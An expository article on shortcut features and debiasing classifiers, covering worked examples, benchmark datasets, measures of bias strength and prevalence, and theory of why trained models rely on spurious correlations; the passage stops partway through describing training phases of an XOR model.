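# Debiasing Learned Models When Shortcut Features Are Pervasive in Training Data

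## What is a shortcut feature, and what does it mean to debias a model?

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but does not predict it, or not in the same way, where people later use the model. Debiasing a model means getting it to stop relying on that feature. Most of the models at issue are classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "cow". A learning algorithm fits the classifier's rule for choosing labels to examples that people have already labelled. The rule can therefore include any regularity that helps to predict those labels, whether or not the developers had it in mind.

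*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a much-cited case from medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

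The problem has many names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe separate research communities that pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of these names, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the task. "Spurious correlation" is a common name for the link between the shortcut and the label. In this literature, "bias" often means the same link, whether or not it is unfair to anyone.

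### Cows, camels and four groups

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives what has become the usual illustration, a thought experiment about a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photos stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, and the classifier then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

Suppose there are 1,000 photos: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. The background is the shortcut feature. The animal's shape is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds wherever the model will be used. A cow on grass is an aligned example because the shortcut points to the correct label, while a cow on sand is a conflicting example because the shortcut points to the wrong one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Learning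 from Failure*, based on whether the unintended rule would classify the example correctly.

*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, the neutral example, which has no feature predictive enough to count as a shortcut. A photo of a cow in front of a white wall would be neutral if white walls were equally common behind both animals. None of the 1,000 photos are neutral, because they all show grass or sand.

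A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one shortcut value, so the photos fall into four groups. For each group, the table compares a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the animal. The second classifier makes some mistakes, for example because a few animals are far away or half hidden.

| Group | Photos | Kind | Background only | Animal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
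| Cows on grass | 475 | aligned | 100% | 92% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | conflicting | 0% | 92% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | aligned | 100% | 92% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | conflicting | 0% | 92% |
| All photos | 1,000 | | 95% | 92% |

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, takes no account of groups. It looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples,

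(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If the two classifiers in the table were the only candidates and the loss simply counted mistakes, ordinary training would choose the background. The customary test would not expose the choice either. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and a random part of these photos has the same 95 to 5 split.

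Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reverses the ranking, with 0% for the background classifier and 92% for the other. This measure is harsh, but it gives a lower bound on average accuracy when only the shares of the four groups change between training and use. Average accuracy is then a weighted mean of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the same argument for losses, noting that the worst possible mixture of the groups consists of a single group. The bound does not apply to images outside the four groups, such as a cow on snow.

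In practice, debiasing a classifier means changing its data, its training or the finished model so that it also does well on examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. Researchers measure the result by worst-group accuracy, or by accuracy on a balanced test set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The background classifier would get 50% on a balanced set of cows and camels. Debiasing can lower average accuracy on data like the training data, as in the drop from 95% to 92%.

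### A shortcut relative to what?

Nothing in the 1,000 photos shows that the background is the wrong feature to rely on. The background classifier is right 95% of the time on photos from the same archive, so someone who only wants to sort more of those may reasonably see nothing to fix. Grass becomes a shortcut when the classifier has to work in places where cows don't stand on grass.

Whether a correlation in the training data harms a model can depend on the task, as an experiment by Nam and colleagues shows. They trained neural networks on images of coloured digits, 99% of which paired each digit with its own colour, and tested them on images without the pairing. Networks trained to name the digit reached 50.34% accuracy, compared with 96.41% for networks trained on images without the pairing. Networks trained to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, reached 99.97%.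 The correlation was equally strong in both tasks but did harm only when the task was to name the digit. This difference has to do with which features are easy for networks to learn.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. This definition seems to avoid the dependence on use, but it does not fit what developers want. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

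Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 defined spuriousness causally. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that it was harmful, or that a human would not use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

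They also report that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean. This is a serious gap because no model can generalise to every distribution. For any correlation, there is some distribution in which it fails. If a feature had to work in all of them, even the shape of a cow would be a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues have a more workable criterion, under which a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Someone still has to decide what to expect, and a guarantee about debiasing means little unless it specifies the range of situations it covers.

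Even when a model's use is fixed, the same feature can be a shortcut in some situations and good evidence in others. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) gives two examples. An image's background can help when the object in front is hidden or ambiguous. For a self-driving car, the speed of traffic in the next lane is sometimes irrelevant, but ignoring it at a pedestrian crossing is dangerous. The definitions used here simplify by treating a feature as either always a shortcut or never one, which makes little difference in the cows and camels example.

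### Three recurring test sets

Colored MNIST adds colour as a shortcut to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of its two versions, from Nam and colleagues, uses ten digits and ten colours, and between 95% and 99.5% of the training images show a digit in the colour assigned to it. On a balanced test set, a model trained in the ordinary way got 77.63% of images right when the training figure was 95%, and 35.34% when it was 99.5%.

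Arjovsky and colleagues' version has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and each digit is coloured red or green. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

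In the ten-colour version, the digit determines the label, so a model that uses only the digit would have the best possible accuracy even on the training data. In the two-colour version, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so any model that ignores colour loses accuracy on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their real-world example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that the doctor had but the photograph does not show, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use it.

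Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset, which is similar to the cow and camel example, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, while the test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. A network trained in the ordinary way until it fit its training images perfectly had an accuracy of 97.3% on average (with the groups weighted as in the training data) and 60.0% on the worst group.

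In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is the person's sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. Unlike the correlation in Waterbirds, which researchers constructed, this one was already in the photographs. Some researchers use CelebA for other tasks, such as predicting heavy make-up, and their scores are not comparable with the ones above.

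### What a method may be given

Debiasing methods differ widely in how much information they need about the shortcut. The most demanding methods need shortcut labels, such as a record of whether each training photo has a grass or sand background. Together with the ordinary labels, these determine each photo's group. The model does not receive the shortcut labels when it is in use. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the availability of group information a strong assumption. It is strong because somebody must first notice the shortcut and then pay for the labelling. Some methods need shortcut labels for only a small part of the data.

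Environment labels require less annotation. An environment is a part of the data, such as one hospital or one year, and the strength of the link between shortcut and label differs between environments. Suppose 500 of the photos come from one country, where 92% are aligned, and 500 from another, where 98% are. The backgrounds are unlabeled, but each photo is labeled with its country. The background is then more predictive in one country than in the other, while the animal's shape is equally predictive in both, and a method can look for this difference. Such records often exist but are later discarded. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled together digits from different writers, which destroyed the evidence of what stays stable across writers.

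Many debiasing methods get only inputs and labels, as ordinary training does. They have to replace the missing information about the shortcut with an assumption, commonly that the network will learn the shortcut sooner or more easily than the core feature.

Besides what a method needs for training, developers need a separate validation set to compare and choose settings such as the length of training. In Waterbirds that set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues warn that the choice would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed set, which is what a random split of real data would give. Delzer and Bender tested debiasing methods under roughly those conditions, with little data and very few conflicting examples, and found the choice of settings unreliable.

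### Two senses of "pervasive"

A shortcut can be pervasive because most of the training examples carry it, as all of the 1,000 photos do. Such high shares are common in benchmarks that researchers build to study shortcuts, and much less common elsewhere. Kuang and colleagues measured the share of examples with a biased feature. It was 100% in the existing benchmarks they examined, but 8% in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, where they looked at the link between men and skateboards.

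A shortcut can also be pervasive because few or no examples contradict it. A method that finds the 50 conflicting photos can give them more weight. But if we replaced them with 25 more cows on grass and 25 more camels on sand, no conflicting photos would remain, and the background would predict every label as well as the animal does.

Neither sense implies the other. If we add 9,000 indoor photos of both animals, taken in front of the same kinds of wall, to the 500 photos of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand, only a tenth of the photos carry the shortcut, but still none contradicts it. A model has to learn what the animals look like to label the indoor photos. But a rule that uses the animal's appearance indoors and the background outdoors fits all 10,000 photos just as well as a rule that always uses appearance, and it will still label a cow on a beach as a camel.

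When two rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, could do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently on tests of a particular weakness. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use the term "diagonal dataset" for data in which several features are perfectly correlated. They argue that no method can pick the intended feature from such data without further information, such as some examples that break the pattern or data from where the model will be used. They add that conference papers often claim to have done so anyway, usually by relying on an unstated assumption.

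## How are the strength and spread of a shortcut measured?

A shortcut can predict the label very well even if it appears in only a few examples. Its strength and spread are therefore separate quantities, but several common measures mix them. For example, a second invented dataset also has 500 photos of cows and 500 of camels, but the backgrounds are uninformative. A marker, such as a photographer's watermark, appears in 100 photos, 95 of cows and 5 of camels. The other 900 photos show 405 cows and 495 camels.

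The table compares the marker with the grass and sand of the first dataset.

| Measure | Grass and sand | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cows among photos with grass, or with the marker | 95% | 95% |
| Share of grass, or of the marker, among photos of cows | 95% | 19% |
| Share of conflicting examples | 5% | 0.5% or 41% |
| Conditional entropy of the label | 0.29 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Bias magnitude of grass, or of the marker | 0.83 | 0.83 |
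| Bias magnitude of sand, or of having no marker | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| Bias prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

### Probabilities, counts and entropy

The probability of the label given the shortcut, P(Y|A), is how often a classifier would be right if it predicted that label whenever the shortcut appeared. It doesn't show how common the shortcut is. It is 95% for cows given either grass or the marker, although five times as many photos have grass. It also doesn't account for how common the label is. If 95% of all photos showed cows, about 95% of the photos with any feature unrelated to cows would too.

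Benchmark designers often fix the reverse probability, P(A|Y), as when Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. This probability can be very misleading when a label or a shortcut value is rare. In the marker dataset, 99% of camels have no marker, but a photo without the marker shows a camel only 55% of the time. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger case, a collection of chest X-rays in which 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients come from another. Pneumonia is so rare in the collection that, by the paper's group counts, only about 14% of the scans from the first source show it.

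*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with base rates. It defines a dataset as biased if P(Y|A) differs from P(Y), or P(A|Y) from P(A). The two conditions are equivalent because P(Y|A)/P(Y) always equals P(A|Y)/P(A). For cows and the marker, both ratios are 1.9.

The share of conflicting examples depends on how we treat photos without the marker. If a shortcut rule has to label every photo, the most accurate label for unmarked ones is "camel". The rule then mislabels 405 unmarked cows and 5 marked camels, so 41% of the dataset conflicts with it. If unmarked photos count as neutral, only the 5 marked camels conflict, or 0.5%. Neither percentage measures the conflict rate among marked photos, which is one in twenty, the same as for grass.

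Nam and colleagues use conditional entropy, and call a dataset biased when H(Y|A) is close to zero and some rule can read the shortcut from the input. The formula is

H(Y|A) = −Σₐ P(a) Σᵧ P(y|a) log₂ P(y|a).

The inner sum is the uncertainty about the label when we know the shortcut has the value a. It is one bit when two labels are equally likely and zero when the label is certain. The outer sum averages this uncertainty over the shortcut's values, weighted by how often each occurs. Grass and sand each leave 0.29 bits. The marker also leaves 0.29 bits when present, but it is absent 90% of the time, and its absence leaves 0.99 bits. The average is therefore 0.1 × 0.29 + 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.92 bits, even though the marker, when present, is as predictive as grass.

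H(Y|A) also needs to be compared with H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before we know the shortcut. If 99% of photos showed cows, H(Y|A) could not exceed 0.08 bits even for an irrelevant feature. Mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), corrects for this. It is 0.71 bits for the backgrounds and 0.08 for the marker, so it still mixes strength with spread. Conditional entropy is most useful when it is exactly zero, which means the shortcut determines the label. A later theorem on when debiasing is impossible relies on that case.

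### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

In the latest version of their paper, from May 2025, Kuang and colleagues measure strength separately for each value of the shortcut. The bias magnitude of a value a is

ρ(a) = Σᵧ P(y) log [P(y) / P(y|a)].

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of labels in the whole dataset is from the distribution among examples with the value a. It is zero if a gives no information about the label. For grass, with natural logarithms, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. The marker has the same magnitude, because 95% of the marked photos also show cows.

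Spread then has its own measure. Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose shortcut value has a magnitude above a threshold θ:

Prv(θ) = Σ P(a), summed over all values a with ρ(a) > θ.

At a threshold of 0.1, both grass and sand count as biased and the prevalence is 1. In the other dataset only the marker counts, so the prevalence is 0.1 and the 900 unmarked photos are neutral.

Kuang and colleagues prefer divergence to entropy because two distributions can be equally uncertain but favor opposite labels. Suppose 80% of all photos show cows, but only 20% of photos with sand do. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases, although the odds of a cow are reversed in photos with sand. This objection applies to single values of a shortcut. When conditional entropy is averaged over all the shortcut's values, it equals the label's entropy, H(Y), only if the shortcut and the label are independent.

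The new measures also have a weakness, because they count examples below a threshold magnitude as neutral, even when the shortcut is real. With two equally common labels, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a shortcut value that is right about 71% of the time, so all the examples of a shortcut that is right 70% of the time count as neutral. Rare labels make shortcuts even easier to miss. In the X-ray collection, the two sources have magnitudes of only about 0.09 and 0.02, so the measured prevalence is zero, even though the designers built in the link deliberately.

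### What the survey found

At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues measured a prevalence of 100% in the standard benchmarks, 8% in COCO and 15% in COMPAS, a set of scores from a commercial algorithm that rates how likely convicted people are to reoffend. In COMPAS, they examined the link between race and risk level. Prevalence in the two real datasets, COCO and COMPAS, was lower than in the benchmarks at every threshold they tried.

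In COCO, as in the marker example, the feature is fairly predictive but few images have it. In COMPAS, the spread and the magnitudes are both low. Kuang and colleagues built test sets of both kinds, and several debiasing methods did worse on them than ordinary training.

### Does high prevalence require balanced data?

They also argue from theory that high prevalence should be unusual outside benchmarks. Their two propositions assume that the label and the shortcut each have two values, + and −, and that the shortcut value + goes with the label +. In place of the KL divergence they use a simpler measure of strength, the rise in the probability of the matching label as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

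φ₊ = [P(Y=+|A=+) − P(Y=+)] / [1 − P(Y=+)],

with φ₋ defined in the same way for the value −. Prevalence is high, in this part of the paper, if both fractions exceed θ.

According to the first proposition, high prevalence implies that the shortcut and the label have matched marginals, meaning that P(A=+) equals P(Y=+). The argument starts from the fact that the overall share of each label is an average over the two shortcut values. If few examples have the value +, even a large shift in their labels requires only a small opposite shift among the rest. A little algebra turns this into

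φ₋ / φ₊ = [P(A=+) / P(A=−)] / [P(Y=+) / P(Y=−)].

Neither fraction can be greater than 1, so both can exceed θ only if the right-hand side lies between θ and 1/θ. This condition forces the marginals to be equal only in the limit as θ approaches 1. With balanced labels, P(A=+) must lie between 47% and 53% for a threshold of 0.9, between 33% and 67% for 0.5, and between 9% and 91% for 0.1.

The proposition therefore has almost no content at low thresholds. A threshold of 0.1 also means something different here than in the survey. In the marker dataset, the fractions are 0.9 for the marker and 0.1 for its absence, so the absence of a marker is exactly at the threshold, but its KL magnitude of 0.005 is far below it.

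The second proposition assumes matched marginals, P(A=+) = P(Y=+) = p, and uses the KL magnitude again. As p falls from one half towards zero with φ fixed, the magnitude rises towards −log(1−φ) for the rare value and falls towards zero for the common one. Kuang and colleagues conclude that high prevalence also requires uniform marginals, with both values equally common.

The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If φ is 0.9, as in the cow and camel data, the common value stays above the threshold of 0.1 until p drops to about 7%. In Waterbirds, only about 23% of the training images show waterbirds and about 26% show water, but the magnitudes are roughly 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land, so the prevalence is 1.

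Neither proposition covers shortcuts with more than two values. Suppose 50% of the photos have grass, 40% have sand and 10% have snow. Suppose also that 95% of the animals on grass are cows and 95% of those on sand or snow are camels. Every background then has a magnitude of 0.83 and prevalence is 1, although the backgrounds are far from equally common.

The argument establishes only that a rare shortcut value cannot make a whole dataset highly biased when the labels are balanced. Whether shortcuts in real data are mostly rare is an empirical question.

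### Do a few datasets support a general claim?

Kuang and colleagues describe real-world bias as low in magnitude and low in prevalence. Besides COCO and COMPAS, they plot the Adult dataset, with race and income, and the German credit dataset, with age and creditworthiness, and neither resembles the benchmarks. CelebA, with heavy make-up as the label and sex as the shortcut, does resemble these constructed datasets, with most examples in two large aligned groups.

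The result for CelebA also depends on the task. If the label is hair colour, the counts that Yang and colleagues list imply that about 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond. The magnitude is about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. Only the photos of men exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is about 0.42.

MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, fits the general claim better. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa and colleagues use it because words such as "never" and "nothing" often accompany contradictions, a habit of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. Only the pairs containing such words, about 7% of the total, pass the threshold, so the prevalence is about 0.07.

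These cases show that a prevalence of 1 is a poor default assumption about real data, but they do not establish a typical value. Most became test cases because researchers already knew of a bias in them, and each figure describes one label and one shortcut that somebody chose.

Prevalence covers only one shortcut at a time. The 8% in COCO refers to the link between men and skateboards, and other objects in the same photographs may have links of their own. If ten features each affected a different 8% of the images, each prevalence would be low, but 80% of the images would contain a shortcut.

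### What the counts leave out

All the measures so far describe only the data, not the model. This is a limitation because an equally strong correlation can harm one task and not another, as Nam and colleagues' coloured digits showed. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that sees only shades of grey and so cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the digit.

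They propose a measure, K, that includes how hard the shortcut and the intended task are to learn. It compares an ordinary model with a second one whose training gives more weight to examples from small groups:

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)].

Both probabilities refer to the test group with the worst results. A high K means that reweighting helps that group a lot, which suggests that the shortcut was the main difficulty. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds raised K and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it, as they should.

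Ranking datasets by K can reverse the order given by association alone. Yang and colleagues measured association as normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA with hair colour as the label. Bell and colleagues found a K of 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, the highest of the eleven benchmarks they compared. The drawbacks are that K depends on the model as well as the dataset, and that developers have to train two models to calculate it.

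*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the information about the label that the shortcut contains and the core feature lacks. This suits the two-colour digits, where colour predicts the noisy labels better than shape does, but it suits the cows and camels less well. If the animal's shape always determined the label, the background could add no information and the score would be zero, even though a network might still learn the background because it is easier. Halder and colleagues found a high score for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but they first compressed the images into a small number of clusters, so the score also depends on how much information about each bird's appearance the compression preserved.

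### Every measure needs shortcut labels

None of these quantities can be calculated from inputs and ordinary labels alone. Someone has to record which photos have grass or a marker, and the same records are needed to form the groups for K. Halder and colleagues' measure requires core and shortcut features to be separated in advance. Do and colleagues point out that shortcut labels may miss some biases, particularly those that vary continuously. To use the formulas above for a continuous shortcut such as brightness, developers would have to divide its range into intervals, and the result would depend on the boundaries they chose.

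Using a random sample takes less work but makes rare conflicts hard to measure. In a sample of 200 photos from the marker dataset, about 20 would have the marker, and about one of those would show a camel. About a third of such samples would contain no marked camel, which would make the estimate of P(camel|marker) zero and the estimated bias magnitude infinite. Prevalence is more stable, because it depends only on whether the magnitude exceeds the threshold and on how many photos have the marker.

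## Why do models rely on a shortcut when some examples contradict it?

In the cow and camel example, ordinary training produced a model that relied on the background because using the background led to 50 mistakes and using the animal led to 80. Large neural networks can fit every training example, so a difference in training mistakes doesn't explain why they rely on a shortcut. The Waterbirds network that did so badly on its worst group had fit even the few training images where the background doesn't match the bird.

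When many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, they all have the same training accuracy, so the result depends on which one the learning algorithm tends to find. There are several reasons it may find one that uses the shortcut.

### Memorising the exceptions

A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough adjustable parameters to fit all its training examples. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain that such a model can use a shortcut for most examples and memorise the ones that contradict it. It memorises them using incidental details that identify one example and carry no information about any other.

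The proof is about a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts a label, +1 or −1, from the sign of the total. Each example has a core feature, equal to the label plus random noise, and a shortcut feature, equal to the shortcut's value plus separate noise. It also has a very large number of features that are pure noise. With enough of these pure-noise features, the noise patterns of any two examples are almost unrelated. Adding one example's pattern to the weights can then correct the prediction for that example while barely changing the others.

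Many weight settings fit all the examples. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. With a standard loss and no other constraint, it gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among classifiers that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Each memorised example adds to the norm, so gradient descent tends towards classifiers that memorise few examples.

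Suppose n examples include m conflicting ones, and v is the typical squared length of an example's noise pattern. A classifier that uses the shortcut and not the core feature has to memorise only the conflicting examples, and Sagawa and colleagues construct one with

‖w‖² ≤ k₁ + k₂m/v.

A classifier that uses the core feature and not the shortcut has to memorise every example whose core feature is too noisy, which is a constant fraction of the whole dataset. Every such classifier has

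‖w‖² ≥ k₃n/v.

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants. If m is small enough compared with n, the classifier that uses the shortcut has the smaller norm.

Counting the photos that must be memorised gives a rough version of this comparison. A classifier that uses the background must memorise 50 photos, and one that uses the animal must memorise 80. If the animal alone gave the right label 97% of the time, only 30 photos would need memorising, fewer than with the background. The count is rough because some examples need larger corrections than others and because a classifier can use both features, a case the full proof covers.

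The share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label matters, as does the amount of noise in the core feature relative to the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues varied both in simulations with 3,000 examples, using a training loss that gave every group equal total weight. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on the worst group only when both quantities were high enough. When the groups were the same size, overparameterised models performed best.

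The theorem covers a much more extreme case than the photos. It guarantees an error of at least two thirds on the worst group if at most one example in 2,001 conflicts with the shortcut, at least 100 examples conflict with it, and the shortcut is almost free of noise. Meeting these conditions requires a dataset of at least about 200,000 examples. The evidence for conflicting shares of 5% or 10% comes from simulations and experiments.

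Wrong labels have a similar effect to a noisy core feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, start from a core feature that predicts every label and then flip a share η of the labels at random. If p is the share of aligned examples and C is the average cost of memorising one example, the classifier that uses the shortcut has the smaller norm, with high probability, when

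‖core weights‖² − ‖shortcut weights‖² ≥ n(1 − p)(1 − 2η)C.

The right-hand side is the penalty for the additional examples that a classifier has to memorise if it uses the shortcut. If 50 of 1,000 photos are conflicting and no labels are flipped, there are 50 such examples. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a classifier that uses the animal has to memorise the 200 flipped photos, while one that uses the background has to memorise 230 (190 flipped aligned photos and 40 unflipped conflicting ones). The difference falls to 30, so a smaller gap in complexity between the two features is enough to favour the shortcut. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the core feature gave a smaller norm than the shortcut when there was no label noise, but a larger one when there was.

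### Geometric skew: a perfect core feature can still lose

Models rely on shortcuts even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this case. It also assumes that the core feature has the same distribution in training and use, that the shortcut takes only two values, and that within each class the shortcut is unrelated to the details of the core feature.

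The simplest dataset of this kind has a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut of +1 or −1, so all examples fall on four points. Here the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Putting a weight s on the shortcut would raise the scores of the aligned examples but lower those of the conflicting ones by the same amount. To compensate, the core weight would have to rise from 1 to 1 + s, which increases the norm. This holds even if only one example in a million conflicts, because the max-margin classifier depends on which points occur, not how often.

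Real images of the same class, such as cows, do not all look the same. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm needed to separate the classes using only the core features in MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it grew with the number of training examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

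This growth makes the shortcut useful. A classifier that uses only the animal needs a norm large enough to separate all 1,000 photos. If it also uses the background, the background takes care of most of the work on the 950 aligned photos, and the animal weights mainly have to handle the 50 conflicting ones, which takes a much smaller norm. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew. Let r be the norm needed for the conflicting examples divided by the norm needed for all of them. Apart from small correction terms, the weight s on the shortcut satisfies

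1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

As conflicting examples become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound on the shortcut's weight s rises towards 1. Reversing the shortcut's value in an example with a score of 1 lowers the score to 1 − 2s, so the classifier mislabels the example if s is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees such a weight only if r is below 1/16, and it is uninformative once r exceeds 1/4. As the groups approach equal size, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards 0.

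### Statistical skew: training stops too early

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, but a model trained on it by gradient descent still relies on the shortcut for a long time. At the start, all examples have the same influence on the weights. If a fraction p of the examples are aligned, the first step therefore moves the core weight by 1 unit and the shortcut weight by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 units, which is 0.9 units when p = 0.95. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative importance, but they become smaller as the loss falls.

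For a loss that shrinks exponentially with the score, and for infinitely small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly. If c is the core weight, s the shortcut weight and t the training time,

c + s = ln(1 + 2pt) and c − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The sum is the score of an aligned example, and the difference is the score of a conflicting one. The table shows the ratio s/c, calculated from these formulas, which is the shortcut's weight relative to the core feature's.

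| Training time t | Ratio with 5% conflicting | Ratio with 0.1% conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The ratio stays below 1, so the classifier labels all four points correctly from the start. It makes mistakes when the core feature is weaker at test time than in training. Suppose a half-hidden cow on sand has a core value of 0.5 instead of 1. The classifier labels it a camel until the ratio drops below 0.5, which happens at a training time of about 28 if 5% of the training examples conflict with the shortcut and about 15,000 if 0.1% do.

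Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that for any task that meets their assumptions and has no geometric skew, the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The constant of proportionality grows as the share of conflicting examples shrinks, and it is zero when aligned and conflicting examples are equally common. Longer training therefore reduces the effect of a statistical skew, but extremely slowly. It does not remove the effect of a geometric skew, which would remain even after unlimited training.

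One experiment separated the effect of the data's geometry on neural networks from the effect of how often the shortcut matches the label. Every image appeared twice in the dataset, once with a shortcut that matched its label and once with one that conflicted. The matching images were then copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which left the geometry unchanged because copies add no new points. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the skewed data were more sensitive to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data.

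Including each of the 50 conflicting photos 19 times instead would balance the totals and remove the statistical skew. The geometric skew would remain, because there would still be only 50 different conflicting photos. Giving those photos more weight in the loss has the same limitation, which matters for the reweighting methods in the next section.

### A network that has to build the core feature

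Unlike these linear models, whose features are given in advance, a neural network has to construct its features from the input, and a shortcut may need much less construction. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) presents a theorem about such a case.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). This rule is the core feature, and it holds for every example because there is no label noise. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

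The network has two layers of weights and uses ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each weight update from a batch of examples. Every batch is new, so memorising old examples does not help, and the memorisation argument cannot explain the result.

The theorem requires large batches, small initial weights, a small learning rate and a number of neurons within certain limits. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ, the share of conflicting examples, is far smaller than 1/log d, where d is the number of values in each input. This share must therefore approach zero as d grows, which is what LaBonte and Muthukumar mean by a maximally strong correlation. When d is a million, 1/log d is about 7%, but the condition only describes behavior as d grows and doesn't set a cut-off for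 any particular d.

Training then goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes the neuron's output support the shortcut's prediction.
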